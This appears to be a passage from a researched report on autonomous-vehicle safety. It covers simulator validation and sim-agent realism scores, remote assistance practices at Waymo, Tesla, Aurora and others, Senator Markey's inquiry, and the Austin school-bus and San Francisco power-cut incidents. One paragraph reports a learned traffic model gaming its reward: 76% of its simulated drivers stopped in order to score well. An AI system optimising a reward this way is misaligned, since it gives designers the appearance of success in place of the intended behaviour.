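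An experiment with a model car and its simulator cannot establish how large Waymo's errors are, but it does support Waymo's preference for recorded sensor data, which resembles the mixed-reality tests more than pure simulation. By the same reasoning, Waymo's fully synthetic scenes deserve more suspicion, and they are also the scenes that Waymo cannot check on the track.

### Scoring simulated people

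Most public evidence about simulated people comes from *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, which compares 32 simulated versions of an eight-second scene with what really happened. The current scoring rules, which Waymo's *Sim Agents* sets out, cover ten features:

- **Movement:** speed, acceleration, rate of turning, and how quickly that rate changes
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, collisions, and the time until a collision if nobody changed speed
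- **Use of the road:** distance to the road's edge, leaving the road, and running a red light

For each road user, the scoring program builds a histogram of a feature's simulated values and looks up how common the real values are in it. It then takes a weighted average of the results.

Suppose a real driver travels at 5 metres per second for four seconds and then at 10 for another four. If a model reproduces this exactly in all 32 versions, half its speed values are 5 and half are 10. Each real value then gets a probability of 0.5, which makes the model's overall speed score 0.5. An exact copy scores less than 1 because the histogram pools all eight seconds. A model that drove at 10 first and then at 5 would get the same score.

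Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, list two scores that serve as reference points, 0.833 for a replay of the real recordings and 0.399 for a crude model in which everyone keeps a constant speed. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports the highest score in recent papers, 0.7865 for its own model, and lists eight other models between 0.773 and 0.786. The best models thus score about 89% of the way from the crude model to the replay. The top four are within 0.001 of each other, so their order means little.

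Scores from different years are not comparable. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* notes that the metric's features and weights change every year. The winner of the first challenge scored 0.5168 at the time, according to *Multiverse Transformer* (2023). The same entry scores 0.645 under a revised version of the metric, which Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* says calculates collisions and departures from the road more accurately. Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026, but its *Challenges* page says the leaderboards remain open.

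### What a realism score leaves out

Simulated drivers can crash far more often than real ones even when their models score highly. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports collision rates of 5.5% and 4.7% in eight-second scenes for two models that score about 0.76. Liu and colleagues used a Michigan crash rate of three per million miles. At 25 miles per hour, a driver with that rate would crash in about one eight-second scene in six million.

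This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the real recordings contain false collisions too. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse checked 5,000 recorded scenes and found apparent collisions in 4.2% of the trajectories and apparent departures from the road in 16.3%. She attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors, such as a slightly oversized box around a car. Some of the collisions in simulation may have the same cause, but engineers still cannot get a believable crash rate by counting collisions in the simulated traffic.

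The labelling errors also distort the score. Cornelisse tested a hypothetical driver that copied the real recordings exactly but never hit anything or left the road. Because the benchmark rewards models for reproducing the false events, this driver scored only 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. In a separate test, adding one collision to each of the 32 versions cut a perfect copy's score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every moment of a single version barely changed it.

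Her argument is strongest on labelling errors. The Waymo researchers who created the challenge warn that models designed to avoid collisions may remove the rare bad driving that a safety test needs, and that their data contains few examples of it. But copying labelling errors does not reproduce the kinds of bad driving found in real traffic or how often they occur.

A better realism score can come with more collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a model that imitates recorded drivers with models that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The imitator had the highest realism score, 0.755, but a higher collision rate.

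Imitation is also limited because the recordings come from a single car. If a driver ahead brakes for a fallen branch that the recording car's sensors miss, the log shows a sudden stop with no visible reason. A model trained on that log may learn to brake unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a second network that scores each possible action using the whole simulated scene. In their tests, it reduced collisions by 31% and traffic violations by 33%.

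The challenge also leaves out people who appear after the simulation begins, so a model can do well without ever simulating a child who steps out from behind a parked van. Entrants model both the self-driving car and the traffic around it, whereas a company needs simulated traffic that responds sensibly to driving software that is new to the traffic model.

*AutoWorld* includes a test of this kind on a different dataset. When its model controlled every vehicle, the collision rate was 8.1%. When separate planning software drove one of the cars, that car collided with the simulated traffic at a rate of 10.5% with a rule-based planner and 13.1% with a learned one. A rival model, Nexus, had rates of 34.5% and 38.3% with the same two planners. Some of these collisions may be the planners' fault, but because the planners didn't change, most of the difference between the models must come from the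 simulated traffic. A company that tested its software with Nexus could spend a long time investigating crashes caused by the traffic model.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

No simulator will match the road in every respect. Kusano and colleagues say that a simulator should be as accurate as the purpose of the test requires. They say other approaches to checking simulators use the same standard, and cite two ISO documents and an annex to guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the UN's forum on vehicle regulations.

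An assessor judges whether a simulator is credible for a stated use, so a new use needs new evidence. Waymo's mannequin tests support using its simulator for conflicts with pedestrians on city streets. They provide little evidence for using it to test closed freeway lanes, where the car has to detect cones from much further away and at more than twice the speed. For that use, Waymo would need to show that the simulated sensors detect cones at the same distance as real sensors, and that the simulated car slows down at the same rate as the real car.

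The UN guidelines also suggest scenario tests as part of certification. An authority that certified cars this way could demand evidence that the simulator is accurate enough for each use. Without such an authority, the company sets the accuracy standard and judges whether its own simulator meets it.

### When a model generates the scene

Engineers can check a replayed drive against the original recording. No such recording exists for a tornado generated by the Waymo World Model, so they need other reasons to trust the simulation.

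Software can drive differently in a realistic-looking simulator than on a real road because it can respond to differences in an image that a person would hardly notice. In the model-car experiment, the researchers covered the simulator's floor with detailed photographs of the real floor and matched the lane markings. The camera program still left the simulated track in every run on the hard course, although it drove the real version without trouble.

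The physics can also be wrong in a scene that looks right. One of Waymo's clips shows a drive across the Golden Gate Bridge in light snow. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 miles per hour and can brake at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road but only 2.5 on snow. It needs about 13 metres to stop on the dry road and 36 on the snow. If the simulator adds snow to the images but leaves the tyres with their dry-road grip, the simulated car will stop in time to avoid hazards that a real car would hit.

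Simulated drivers can also behave unrealistically, particularly when engineers steer them towards a chosen style. Lu and colleagues trained a model whose drivers they could make calmer by rewarding lower speeds. In an early version, 76% of the drivers stopped, which earned a high reward but did not produce useful traffic. The researchers found the fault only because they measured speed and stopping separately from the reward. Drivers in a later version kept 95% of the recorded speed.

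Independent tests of driving world models are hard to find, but *AutoWorld* reports tests of its own, much simpler world model, which predicts which parts of the space around the car will be occupied. The score is the volume occupied in both the prediction and reality, divided by the volume occupied in at least one of them. The model scored 0.87 for stationary things and 0.71 for moving ones. If the predicted and real objects are the same size, about 7% of the stationary volume and 17% of the moving volume was in the wrong place.

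Not all of this is error, because a simulated pedestrian may reasonably turn left where the real one turned right. But it suggests that a world model can simulate streets more accurately than it simulates the people moving through them, who matter more in a collision test. When training gave no extra weight to movement, the figure for moving things fell to 0.58.

Waymo could test its model by generating versions of drives that it had kept out of the training data. Engineers would run the same software on the real and generated sensor data, then check whether it detected the same objects and braked at the same moments. This would show how often the model changes something in ordinary scenes that affects the car's driving, but it would not prove that a generated tornado is accurate.

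Even an accurate simulator cannot reveal a failure in a situation that nobody simulates. TTNews reported that Waymo would not say whether it had simulated stopped school buses or mass power cuts, and the remedy depends on the answer. If Waymo's software had passed simulations of these situations, the simulator gave false confidence and needs correcting. If Waymo had not run them, the simulator may be accurate, and the fault lies in how the company chooses its tests.

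## How remote assistance works

When a driverless vehicle's software cannot interpret a scene, remote staff can advise the vehicle. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares this work at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to a dispatcher giving information to a truck driver. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while its staff answer one car's question and then wait for the next.

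Aurora gave its account in a letter to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who had sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven companies replied in February and March 2026. Readers can use the letters to compare the companies, but nearly all the information in them is self-reported.

### One request, step by step

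Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car whose software cannot determine which lane is closed at roadworks because the cones are in an unusual pattern. The car sends a question to a pool of staff, whom Waymo calls agents.

Waymo's system sends each request to an available agent certified for that type of request. The simplest requests are checks on whether the car is empty or clean, and the most complex involve finding a way around an obstacle. An agent's account gives access only to the tools the agent has passed a test to use.

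The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video, for example to check whether a worker has just moved traffic cones. The agent then responds, for example by indicating that the cones close the right lane. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to follow.

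The car's software keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent to answer. Waymo says in its letter to Markey that the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. This is partly because the software requests help early, sometimes when it could confidently proceed without it. When an agent answers, Waymo says the response takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent needs to look at the scene.

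When advice arrives, the software compares it with what the sensors detect, then follows it, delays acting on it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the agent proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. Waymo says that every release cycle includes a check that the software refuses unsafe paths, but it hasn't published the results.

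This check protects against some mistakes better than others. If an agent draws a path through a cyclist, the car can reject the path because it has detected the cyclist. But if the car requests help because it can't determine which lane the cones close, it has little to compare the answer with. The same is true of any question about what something means. The NTSB has found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer.

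Waymo's most experienced agents form an Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, which handles collisions, police and towing. During a police response to a shooting in Austin, an officer got into a Waymo car after about 30 seconds, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). He then took nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

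### When nobody answers

A remote agent may be busy, or the car may lose its mobile connection. Waymo says its cars can then keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. If one of Waymo's four centres fails, the system sends the work to another. Aurora requires that a truck not become less safe if it gets no answer, for whatever reason. The truck might, for instance, pull off the freeway. Motional, Nuro and Zoox also say their vehicles can reach a safe stop on their own. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if too few people are free.

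A car that has stopped may still be unable to continue. Waymo and Motional then send someone to deal with it in person.

All this works if the car can still drive safely where it is. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) considers a car that calls for help because it has reached a construction site outside its operational design domain. A remote operator guides it in, but the connection fails halfway through. The ADS may then be unable to stop safely, because it wasn't designed to drive there. It could hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. In an earlier simulation study, several of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line on a city street could be unsafe for that reason.

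Their remedy is to allow remote help only where the car can still reach a minimal risk condition without a connection, using a separate system built for that purpose if necessary. This seems a better rule than requiring a reliable network, since no mobile network is reliable enough to count on. It also suggests asking the companies whether their cars can stop safely if the connection fails partway through a manoeuvre that the car would not have attempted without advice. May Mobility's staff, for example, can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The companies say that their cars stop safely when the connection fails, but they do not address this case in their letters.

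### Where advice ends and driving begins

Most of the companies insist that their staff advise the car and never drive it. The usual definitions come from SAE's J3016 standard, which Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) quote and develop in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision" of information or advice to a driverless vehicle so it can continue its trip when the ADS meets a situation it can't manage. In remote driving, a person at a distance performs in real time part or all of the dynamic driving task, or the fallback when the ADS fails.

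The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE International, built on these definitions in its *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). Aurora, a member, says it led the work. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes the guide's main example, in which a crew has sprayed temporary lane lines that lead onto the shoulder. The car isn't normally allowed to drive there, so it sends its sensor data to an assistant and follows the lines once the assistant confirms that it may use the shoulder.

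Under the AVSC guide, remote assistance is not safety-critical, because the assistant is not expected to notice a danger and step in. This classification concerns who has the duty to avoid a crash, and a wrong answer can still be harmful. For example, an assistant who mistakenly approves driving on the shoulder sends the car onto it. Waymo's letter also calls its early requests "a helpful safety redundancy", which seems inconsistent with the idea that they serve only to keep the car moving.

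Shi and colleagues offer a more precise test. They divide driving software into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning what to do, and acting by sending commands to the steering, brakes and motor. Whatever equipment the person uses, they are assisting if the car uses their input only to sense or plan, and driving if the input goes straight to the controls. For example, an operator could turn a steering wheel to show that the car should go around an object, and this would still be assistance if the software used the movement only for planning and did its own steering.

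Under this test, a proposed path counts as assistance if the car's software checks it, works out its own speed and steering, and can refuse it. The person proposing the path still has considerable influence. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) ranks several kinds of help by how much responsibility they give the operator. Placing waypoints for the car to follow gives the operator the most, and often makes the car stop and start while the operator works. Choosing among paths that the car suggests gives the operator less, and correcting what the car has perceived, such as the label on an object, gives the least. Waymo's and Motional's agents can place waypoints, although Motional's car first proposes its own plan.

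Waymo's 2 mph tool is harder to classify. Waymo built it to get a stopped car off a fast road and fully onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent prompts the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. The agent is assisting if the car's planning software can refuse the prompt, but driving if the prompt goes directly to the controls. Waymo says the tool is not remote driving but does not explain which path the prompt takes. In February it said that nobody had used the tool outside training.

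Tesla's staff can take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph if the ADS grants access. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says that direct input begins only from a standstill. Either way, this is clearly remote driving under both SAE's definition and Shi and colleagues' test. Tesla describes it as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it, and says that its cars "are not remotely driven under normal operations".

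The definitions differ on how to classify a person who watches a car and can stop it. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts monitoring the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving, even if the person never steers. Shi and colleagues would count someone who shuts down a defective car as an assistant. The British definition seems more useful here, because a company that relies on people to spot danger needs enough of them and needs them to stay alert.

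According to Shi and colleagues, if a remote assistant tells a car that it can drive through an area where it had detected an object, the car may ignore the object and can no longer be relied on to avoid a collision there. They say the assistant then has to watch continuously, even though the task still counts as assistance.

Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the AVSC guide useful in the AutoVision News article. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026), he is much more critical of how Waymo used the distinction. He accepts that the company doesn't fully operate its cars remotely, but thinks this misses the point because a car that has called a person for help is not really in autonomous mode. His objection is fair as far as safety is concerned, since passengers and other road users face the combined mistakes of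 the software and the person, whatever the person's job is called.

The distinction still matters for security. Aurora points out that its trucks have no remote steering or braking function that an attacker could use to drive them. Tesla's cars have such a function, so they need more protection. Tesla says it encrypts the connection, requires staff to log in with a physical device, and limits speed and acceleration.

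### What the seven companies disclosed

The table draws on the letters and on later correspondence that Senator Edward J. Markey's office published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies declined to say how often their cars get help, and none supplied its internal policies. The last column lists what else is missing. "Incidents" means crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part.

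| Company | Where staff work | What staff can do | Driving licence | One-way latency | Also missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | Advise | US | Not given | Staff numbers, incidents |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | US | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Staff numbers, incidents |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Approve or suggest paths, direct the car to stop | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Staff numbers |
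| Nuro | US, cities not named | Give limited, structured advice | US | 200 ms | Staff numbers, incidents |
| Tesla | Austin; Palo Alto, California | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | US, held for at least 3 years | Not given | Staff numbers, incidents |
| Waymo | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | Advise, propose paths, prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | US or Philippine | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Incidents |
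| Zoox | US, cities not named | Advise, suggest paths | US | 333 ms at worst | Staff numbers, typical latency |

Only Motional says outright that remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss. Zoox and May Mobility refer to crash reports they file with NHTSA. Aurora answers the question about incidents by repeating that its staff only give advice, which does not rule out bad advice.

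Training varies widely between companies. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility's starts with a boot camp of several days and a simulation test, followed by supervised work with real vehicles, first off public roads and then on them. Waymo's agents practise on recordings of real events and must pass a separate test for each type of request. They retrain every six months, and an agent who makes a mistake loses certification until they complete remedial training.

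Working hours also differ between companies. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts for three or four days in a row. Waymo's shifts last about nine hours, and some run overnight. May Mobility's staff work during the day, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Aurora's hours seem the riskiest because tired people are more likely to misread a scene, though its staff may also have long quiet spells between requests. None of the companies has published an error rate, so outsiders can't tell which schedule is riskiest.

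These practices developed without a common training standard. The AVSC's 2023 guide offered some ideas, and in August 2026 the consortium published a fuller guide, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026).

### Why advice cannot replace braking

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the car and the remote assistant. Waymo reports latencies of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for the Philippines, and compares these delays to the blink of an eye. At 30 mph, a car travels 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds.

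The person's thinking time matters far more. If an answer took ten seconds, a car that kept going at 30 mph would cover about 134 metres, and a truck at 65 mph about 290. By then a gap in traffic may have closed or a worker may have stepped into the road. So the car has to check the advice against the current scene when the advice arrives, and companies prefer to ask for it when the car has stopped or is moving slowly.

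Remote agents could not brake a car in time in an emergency, even if they were already watching it. In the invented example used for the Santa Monica collision, a pedestrian appears 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 17 mph. Without braking, the car reaches the pedestrian in about 1.05 seconds. Video takes 0.15 seconds to reach an agent in the United States, an attentive person might take 0.9 seconds to react, and the command takes another 0.15 seconds to return, for a total of 1.2 seconds. The car would still be travelling at 17 mph when it hit the pedestrian. For an agent in the Philippines, the total would be 1.4 seconds. Software in the car that responded in 0.58 seconds would have slowed it to about 6 mph before impact.

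Waymo says that requests for remote assistance are not designed to help avoid collisions in real time, and that the automated driving system does all the braking and swerving itself.

Latency directly affects safety when a person drives the car remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in that time, and it would move as far again if the operator's command took as long to return. The speed limit reduces the danger, and at 2 mph the car would move less than 30 centimetres during the same delay. But Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff can drive its cars as fast as 10 mph, did not disclose its latency.

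Markey's office says that neither research nor a federal standard has established how much delay in remote assistance is too much. It criticises the companies for each setting its own limit, and it disputes Waymo's statement that physical distance matters less than the route through the network. Waymo points out that its American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The office answers that messages to the Philippines take two-thirds longer. Both facts are correct, but the extra delay is a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres. That is trivial compared with the several seconds an answer takes.

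A better criticism is that Waymo published only median delays, which don't show how long the slowest messages take. May Mobility's worst-case delay is several times its usual one. Waymo has also not disclosed how long a delay must last before its cars pull over.

### What 43 cars per agent means

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. This ratio rules out a person secretly driving each car, but it is weak evidence of how much help the cars need, because that depends on how often they request help and how long each answer takes. A passage published on Human Progress nevertheless cites the ratio as evidence that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations by itself.

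If each request takes an agent 30 seconds and the 70 agents are busy half the time, they handle 4,200 requests an hour. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or 23,800 an hour, so it would make one request about every 6 miles. If the agents are busy only 5% of the time, it would make one about every 57 miles. The fleet would need a tenth as much help in the second case, but there are 43 cars per agent in both.

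The ratio is also a poor measure for simpler reasons. Some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment. Some agents are dealing with a collision or checking whether a passenger left a mess, rather than helping cars drive. A company can also raise the ratio by letting cars wait longer for an answer, without improving its software.

Comparisons with China have the same problem. The Human Progress passage says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. That minimum shows how cautious the regulators were, not how often the cars needed help. Waymo's letter also suggests that some Chinese and American rivals use remote driving, but that is a competitor's claim.

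The number of requests would be more informative, though it also needs careful interpretation. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen "materially". Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This shows that its cars have improved at getting around obstacles relative to other tasks, but the total number of requests could still have risen, since both figures are shares.

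A car that requests help less often isn't necessarily safer, since an engineer could quickly halve the number of requests by making the software less likely to send them. Koopman told AutoVision News that frequent requests might be a problem for a company's costs, but that the danger is a car that should request help and doesn't because it hasn't detected that it is confused.

### Markey's criticisms and the companies' replies

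Markey's main complaint is that no company will reveal how often people help its cars, which he argues leaves the public unable to judge how autonomous they are. His office considers Tesla's silence the most worrying because its staff can take control of the cars. May Mobility replies that companies count requests for help differently, so their figures would not be comparable and could mislead. That is a good reason to adopt a common definition, but it does little to justify publishing nothing.

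Waymo gives two reasons for withholding the number of remote assistance requests, and they are hard to reconcile. It says the raw number is "not material" to understanding how well the ADS performs, but also that it would give competitors deep insight into Waymo's engineering progress. If competitors could learn that much from the number, so could regulators, and Waymo could address its commercial concern by giving regulators the figures in confidence. The company did offer to keep talking to Markey's office.

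At a Senate hearing on 4 February, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Senator Markey that some of the company's remote agents work in the Philippines (The Straits Times, *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help*, 2026). Markey said that these agents might receive information late, not know American roads, and be more exposed to cyberattacks. He also objected that Waymo was automating driving jobs while relying on cheaper labour abroad. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, has also raised concerns about the remote staff (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

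Peña had no precise figures at the hearing, but Waymo wrote in a letter two weeks later that about half of its agents were in the Philippines. The company says that it needs staff around the clock and around the world, that only American agents handle the most complex events, and that it encrypts all communication with the cars. The Philippine agents work for outside contractors under Waymo's supervision. They must pass an English test and drug tests, and they learn the road rules of the places where the cars drive.

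Waymo's remote agents in the Philippines do not need an American driving licence, which Markey's office calls an unprecedented risk because rules differ between countries. Rules also differ between American states, so a Michigan licence does not prove that an agent knows the law in Texas. Waymo's tests for each type of request could be a better safeguard than a licence, which shows that someone can drive a car but not that they can interpret a camera feed, but Waymo has not published those tests. The simplest way to settle the matter would be to compare how often American and Philippine agents make mistakes on the same type of request, and only Waymo has those figures.

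Markey's office also argues that if a car pulls over when it loses contact with staff, it must depend on them to get through uncertain or dangerous situations. Zoox replies that its robotaxis can operate fully without a connection, and Motional says that stopping is a precaution. A car that stops because it cannot interpret the cones ahead needs a person's help to finish the trip, but it needs that help for safety only if it cannot stop safely on its own. Whether it can is also the issue in Brettin and colleagues' construction site example.

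Finally, he criticises the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The school bus case is evidence that they do not always do so. The office asks whether the agent in that case lacked an American licence or saw outdated video, but it has no evidence for either.

Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, how much latency is acceptable and what qualifications they need, and would require companies to report on their operations. The reporting rule would probably do the most good, because without counts of requests and wrong answers, a regulator would have to guess which limits on latency or location improve safety.

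## How remote assistance fails

No company publishes how often its remote staff give wrong or late answers, so most of what the public knows about these failures comes from a few incidents. Two of the best documented involve Waymo. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's remote agents couldn't keep up with requests from its cars, and cars waited in the road. In Austin in January 2026, an agent responded incorrectly to a car's request for help, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

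### A wrong answer in Austin

The fullest account of the Austin case is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary report of investigation HWY26FH007. At about 7:55 in the morning on 12 January, a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction and nothing dividing them. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, before any other vehicle did. Then:

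1. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

There was no crash, but the car had obeyed the law until it got help. If every agent had been busy, it would probably have stayed where it was for longer.

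The NTSB gives the order of events but no times in seconds, so it isn't clear how long the agent took to answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated video. The order of events casts doubt on that explanation because, by the NTSB's account, three cars had already passed the standing bus before the Waymo car sent the agent its question. Waymo's usual delay of a fraction of a second could not have made the bus's signals appear to be off. The agent was in Michigan, so this mistake can't be blamed on Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines.

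The wording of the question may have contributed to the agent's error. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" could answer either. The agent may also have seen other drivers going past and assumed that the bus wasn't loading. The NTSB has not said why the agent was wrong.

In 2025 Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit its remote assistance. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the auditors spent several days at one of its centres and confirmed that its practices followed the AVSC guide. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has sensible procedures and that its staff follow them, but it doesn't show how often a trained agent gives the wrong answer.

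The letter also says Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time makes sense when a car is blocking traffic, but when a car is stopped for a school bus, the agent can take another ten seconds to look with almost no harm.

### Why the car accepted the answer

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". In Austin, however, a Waymo car acted on a remote assistant's answer that was both wrong and unsafe. The NTSB has not explained why the car's checks did not stop it from doing so.

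The most likely reason is that the checks test for collisions, and the lane past the bus was apparently clear. Waymo likewise said of an earlier software fault, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that its cars could still detect and avoid people as they drove past a stopped bus. That gives some protection, but the law makes drivers wait because a child can step out from behind a bus too late for anyone to brake in time. By Waymo's account, the Santa Monica car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, but it still hit her.

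An invented example shows how a better check might work. Suppose the car's software puts the chance that the signals are active at 70%, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%

Waiting for a parked bus wastes a minute or two, but passing one that is loading could kill a child, so the software shouldn't drive on just because the signals are probably inactive. If passing a loading bus is a thousand times as bad as waiting for a parked one, the car should go only when the chance of active signals is below about 0.1%. At 4.5%, it should wait or ask another agent. If that agent also says "No", and the two make mistakes independently, the chance falls to just under 0.1%.

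The agents' mistakes would not be fully independent, because both would be watching the same video and the traffic flowing past the bus could mislead them both. A simpler rule would be for the car to stay put until its own sensors detect that the stop arms have folded in or the bus has driven away. The car would sometimes wait a long time behind a broken-down bus, but that seems acceptable.

The recall would not have prevented the agent's mistake. It concerned cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on because their software had classified them as blocking the bus. Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin event. The NTSB is also investigating later cases, including one on a special-needs route on 14 January and another on 25 March, which Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes. The agency had not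 determined a probable cause by September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

One question for that report is how many of the other cars had sent a request to an agent. If most had, Waymo needs to change the questions its cars send, the training its agents receive or the weight its software gives their answers. If the Austin agent's mistake was the only one, the main problem is in the driving software.

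### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The cars also sometimes requested an agent's confirmation before going. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days of driverless service, and they had caused no trouble in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

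Waymo blamed the city's gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals, and said slow answers added to it "in some cases". At first it did not say how many. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January that the company had not disclosed how many cars stalled, or when.

At a hearing on 2 March, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, so long stops were common. But the figure counts stops rather than cars, and some of the cars may have been stuck in traffic instead of waiting for an agent, so it doesn't show how much of the delay the backlog caused.

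At the hearing, officials showed video of fire trucks and city buses stuck behind Waymo cars. Waymo runs a hotline for police, fire and ambulance crews who need a car moved. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At least once, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo apologised at the hearing. It said that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. This is arguably the most worrying detail of the episode, because a fire crew calls the hotline when a car is in the way and nobody has moved it. The hotline needs staff who remain free when requests from cars overwhelm everyone else. City officials and Waymo also agreed that the company relies too much on emergency crews to remove its stalled cars.

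The design of the cars' software contributed to the stoppages. Waymo had kept a rule from its early days that made cars request help at junctions they could usually cross without it, and the company's main remedy was a software update. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and he is right that the cars seem to have done what Waymo designed them to do.

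### How the queue builds up

Such a system can quickly run out of staff, as a hypothetical example shows using the 70 agents and 3,000 cars that Waymo reported in February 2026. If each request takes 30 seconds, the agents can answer 8,400 an hour. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour, and the resulting 3,000 requests keep the agents busy 36% of the time.

Then one city loses power. The 2,200 cars elsewhere still each request help once an hour, but the 800 cars in that city now each request it ten times an hour. The total is 10,200 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. After the first hour, a new request waits about 13 minutes.

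A real backlog would not keep growing like this, because a car that is waiting at one junction can't ask about the next. Suppose each car asks again only after it has received an answer and driven on for a while. The cars in the dark city drive for six minutes between requests, and the others for an hour. If w is the number of minutes that a car waits for its answer, the queue stops growing when the cars make as many requests per minute as the agents can answer:

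800 / (6 + w) + 2,200 / (60 + w) = 140

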